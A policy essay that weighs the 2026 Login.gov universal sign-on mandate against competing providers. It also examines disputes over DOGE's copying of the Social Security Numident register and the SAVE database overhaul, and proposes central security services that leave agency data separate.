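The United States is having this argument about logins. On 31 August 2026, the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to make Login.gov, a government-run service, the "universal sign-on" for public websites. The order, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), covers people who log in on their own behalf. Agencies have a year to comply for designated high-impact services and two years for the rest, according to *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* (Kimery, 2026).

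The government's case is mainly about waste. Agencies often pay to verify people whom another agency has already verified, and people have to keep several accounts. Vought also argues that a single service can introduce good security practices everywhere at once. The service's page for agencies, *The public’s one account for government*, says that Login.gov handles security operations for them, which would appeal to any agency that can't fill its security posts.

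Fund (2026), in *Don’t Put All of the Government’s Cybersecurity Eggs in One Basket*, an opinion piece for National Review, takes the opposite side. Fund warns that one breach or outage could lock Americans out of many services, and proposes letting certified providers compete under strict privacy and security standards. The piece opens with recent intrusions at JPMorgan Chase, the CIA, two other spy agencies and a Treasury bureau. These show that strong organisations get attacked, but the victims ran their own separate systems, so the intrusions are poor evidence against a single login.

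"One basket" overstates the order, which still lets agencies offer commercial logins if Login.gov can't serve some group or if many people already rely on another provider (Robles, 2026, *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*). But agencies must promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts and phase out alternatives that don't meet those conditions. In ten years the alternatives may have too few users to serve as a backup, so Fund's worry is reasonable even though the order allows competitors today.

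Whether competition makes logins safer depends on how agencies link providers to accounts. If an agency accepts any provider for any account, impostors can use whichever one has a flaw, as with Estonia's choice of card or phone. If the agency ties each account to one provider, a flaw exposes only that provider's customers, but an outage locks them out because they can't switch to a rival. Fund's proposal can offer a backup login or limit the number of victims, but doing both is hard.

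Competition may also fail to appear. *Identity Crisis* (Kuttner, 2026), another opinion piece, objects to the government's use of ID.me, a private company it calls a for-profit monopoly. Replacing a public monopoly with a private one would still leave a single point of failure.

The order leaves tax, pension and health files with the agencies that hold them, so neither side is arguing about a central store of everybody's records, and the main dangers are impersonation and loss of service. Vought complains that agencies pay companies to check facts that the government may already have on file. Checking them against official registers would save money, but it would also give a login service wide access to those registers. Denmark's experience suggests that an account with that access needs a lookup limit.

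### The copy of the Social Security register

If a whistleblower complaint is right, the Social Security Administration's 300 security professionals could not protect a copy of its records that they did not control. Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had put a live copy of the Numident register in a cloud environment that they ran themselves (Government Accountability Project, *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges*, 2025). Numident holds what people submit when they apply for a Social Security card, including their name, birthplace, citizenship, address, and parents' names and Social Security numbers. The complaint says security lapses put more than 300 million Americans' data at risk.

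According to the complaint, on 12 June 2025 a career official at the agency circulated a risk assessment that called unauthorised access to Numident potentially "catastrophic". It recommended using no live data and leaving the usual infrastructure team in charge. A DOGE-aligned official approved the transfer on 25 June. In July the chief information officer, who owned the cloud accounts, accepted the remaining risk in writing because "the business need is higher than the security risk".

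CyberScoop, citing a report by Senate Democrats, reports that a June assessment put the chance of a catastrophic breach at between 35% and 65%. The assessment is probably the same document. If so, the estimate was a judgement about a plan that lacked safeguards, not a measurement of what happened later.

The agency rejects the allegation. On the day of the complaint, a spokesperson said that the data was in a "long-standing environment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Whistleblower says DOGE copied Social Security data to insecure cloud environment* (2025). In a letter three weeks later, Bisignano called the claim about an unsecured cloud unfounded. He said the data was on a secured and continuously monitored server in the agency's own cloud, and denied that anyone had accessed or shared Numident data without authority. Both sides place the data inside the agency's Amazon cloud, so they disagree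 mainly about who controlled and monitored it there.

Later disclosures damaged the agency's credibility without settling that question. In a January 2026 court notice, which Swift (2026) forwarded to the appeals court, the Justice Department acknowledged that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server in March 2025. The agency had not known about this and could not determine what they had shared. The notice does not confirm the whistleblower's main allegation, because it covers events in March and April and does not mention the June copy. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* (2026) nevertheless describes it as "seemingly" confirming the allegations.

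In March 2026 the agency's inspector general was investigating a second complaint, alleging that a former DOGE engineer had taken Social Security data to a new job on a thumb drive (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026, *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*). In July, two Democratic senators were still asking whether the agency had done a full forensic audit (Whitehouse and Wyden, 2026). There is no public evidence that outsiders have obtained Numident, but without such an audit there may be no way to tell.

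Copies worry security staff because strengthening a well-defended register does little to protect the data while a badly defended copy exists. If the register has a 2% chance of a breach in a year and the copy has a 10% chance, the data has an 11.8% chance of leaking from at least one of them. Halving the risk to the register lowers that only to 10.9%.

### Separation that a government can undo

Borges alleged that one register was copied, whereas a dispute over another American system, SAVE, is about joining records that used to be separate. SAVE was a tool for checking immigrants' status until the Department of Homeland Security rebuilt it to look for non-citizens on voter rolls. The new version covers citizens born in the country, draws on Social Security records and allows bulk searches, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal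 information*. Bulk searches help an election office with a million voters to check, but they would be just as useful to anyone who hijacked the office's account.

A federal court ordered the government to dismantle the new version on 22 June 2026, finding violations of the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act (Campaign Legal Center, *LWV v. DHS Summary Judgment Opinion*). An appeals court voted two to one against reviving it (Martinez, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS’s Overhauled Voter Database*). Later in September the Supreme Court let the overhaul go ahead (Knutson, 2026, *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*). The separation between immigration and Social Security records changed three times in little more than a year without any hacking.

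Separate owners also gave limited protection against DOGE itself, because one executive order required every agency head to give it full access to unclassified records. GAO asked six agencies what their DOGE teams could reach. Four reported access to more than 23 systems between them, but the auditors could not establish the full extent of that access. The other two did not respond. No choice of software prevents this kind of shared failure. The auditors also had to put the same questions to each agency in turn, which is a weakness of distributed defence.

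### Central services around separate data

A government can centralise the defence and leave the data where it is. This arrangement suits the weak points GovAssure found, because a shared team can keep lists of equipment, watch for intrusions and plan emergency responses without holding anybody's tax or health records.

Estonia already does part of this. X-Road's members run the same software, and registers can shut out members who have not updated it. A central team could also use X-Road's message records to spot a sudden jump in lookups without reading the answers.

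Emergency patching is harder to share safely, because a central team's administrator account on all 200 systems would undo their separation. A safer arrangement is for the team to write and test each fix, which every system then fetches automatically and installs after checking signatures from two different bodies. The team then needs no access to the data, though a faulty or malicious update that gets past both bodies could still damage every system.

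Releasing updates in stages limits that damage. The team might send a fix to ten systems, wait six hours and then send it to the other 190, so that a fault would interrupt ten services instead of 200. The wait adds little risk if attackers need five days to exploit the flaw. If AI lets them do it in five hours, most of the systems will still be unpatched when the attacks begin, and the team has to choose between sending every system an update that might be faulty and leaving most of them exposed during the wait.

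The shared team also needs veto power. In Borges's account, the official who accepted the risk of copying the Numident also owned the accounts that held the copy. If copying live data had required the agreement of an outside security body, that official could not have approved it alone, although a determined government could replace anyone who refused.

Central standards also need funding. A GovAssure review can show that a department's systems are weak, but the department still has to pay for the repairs.
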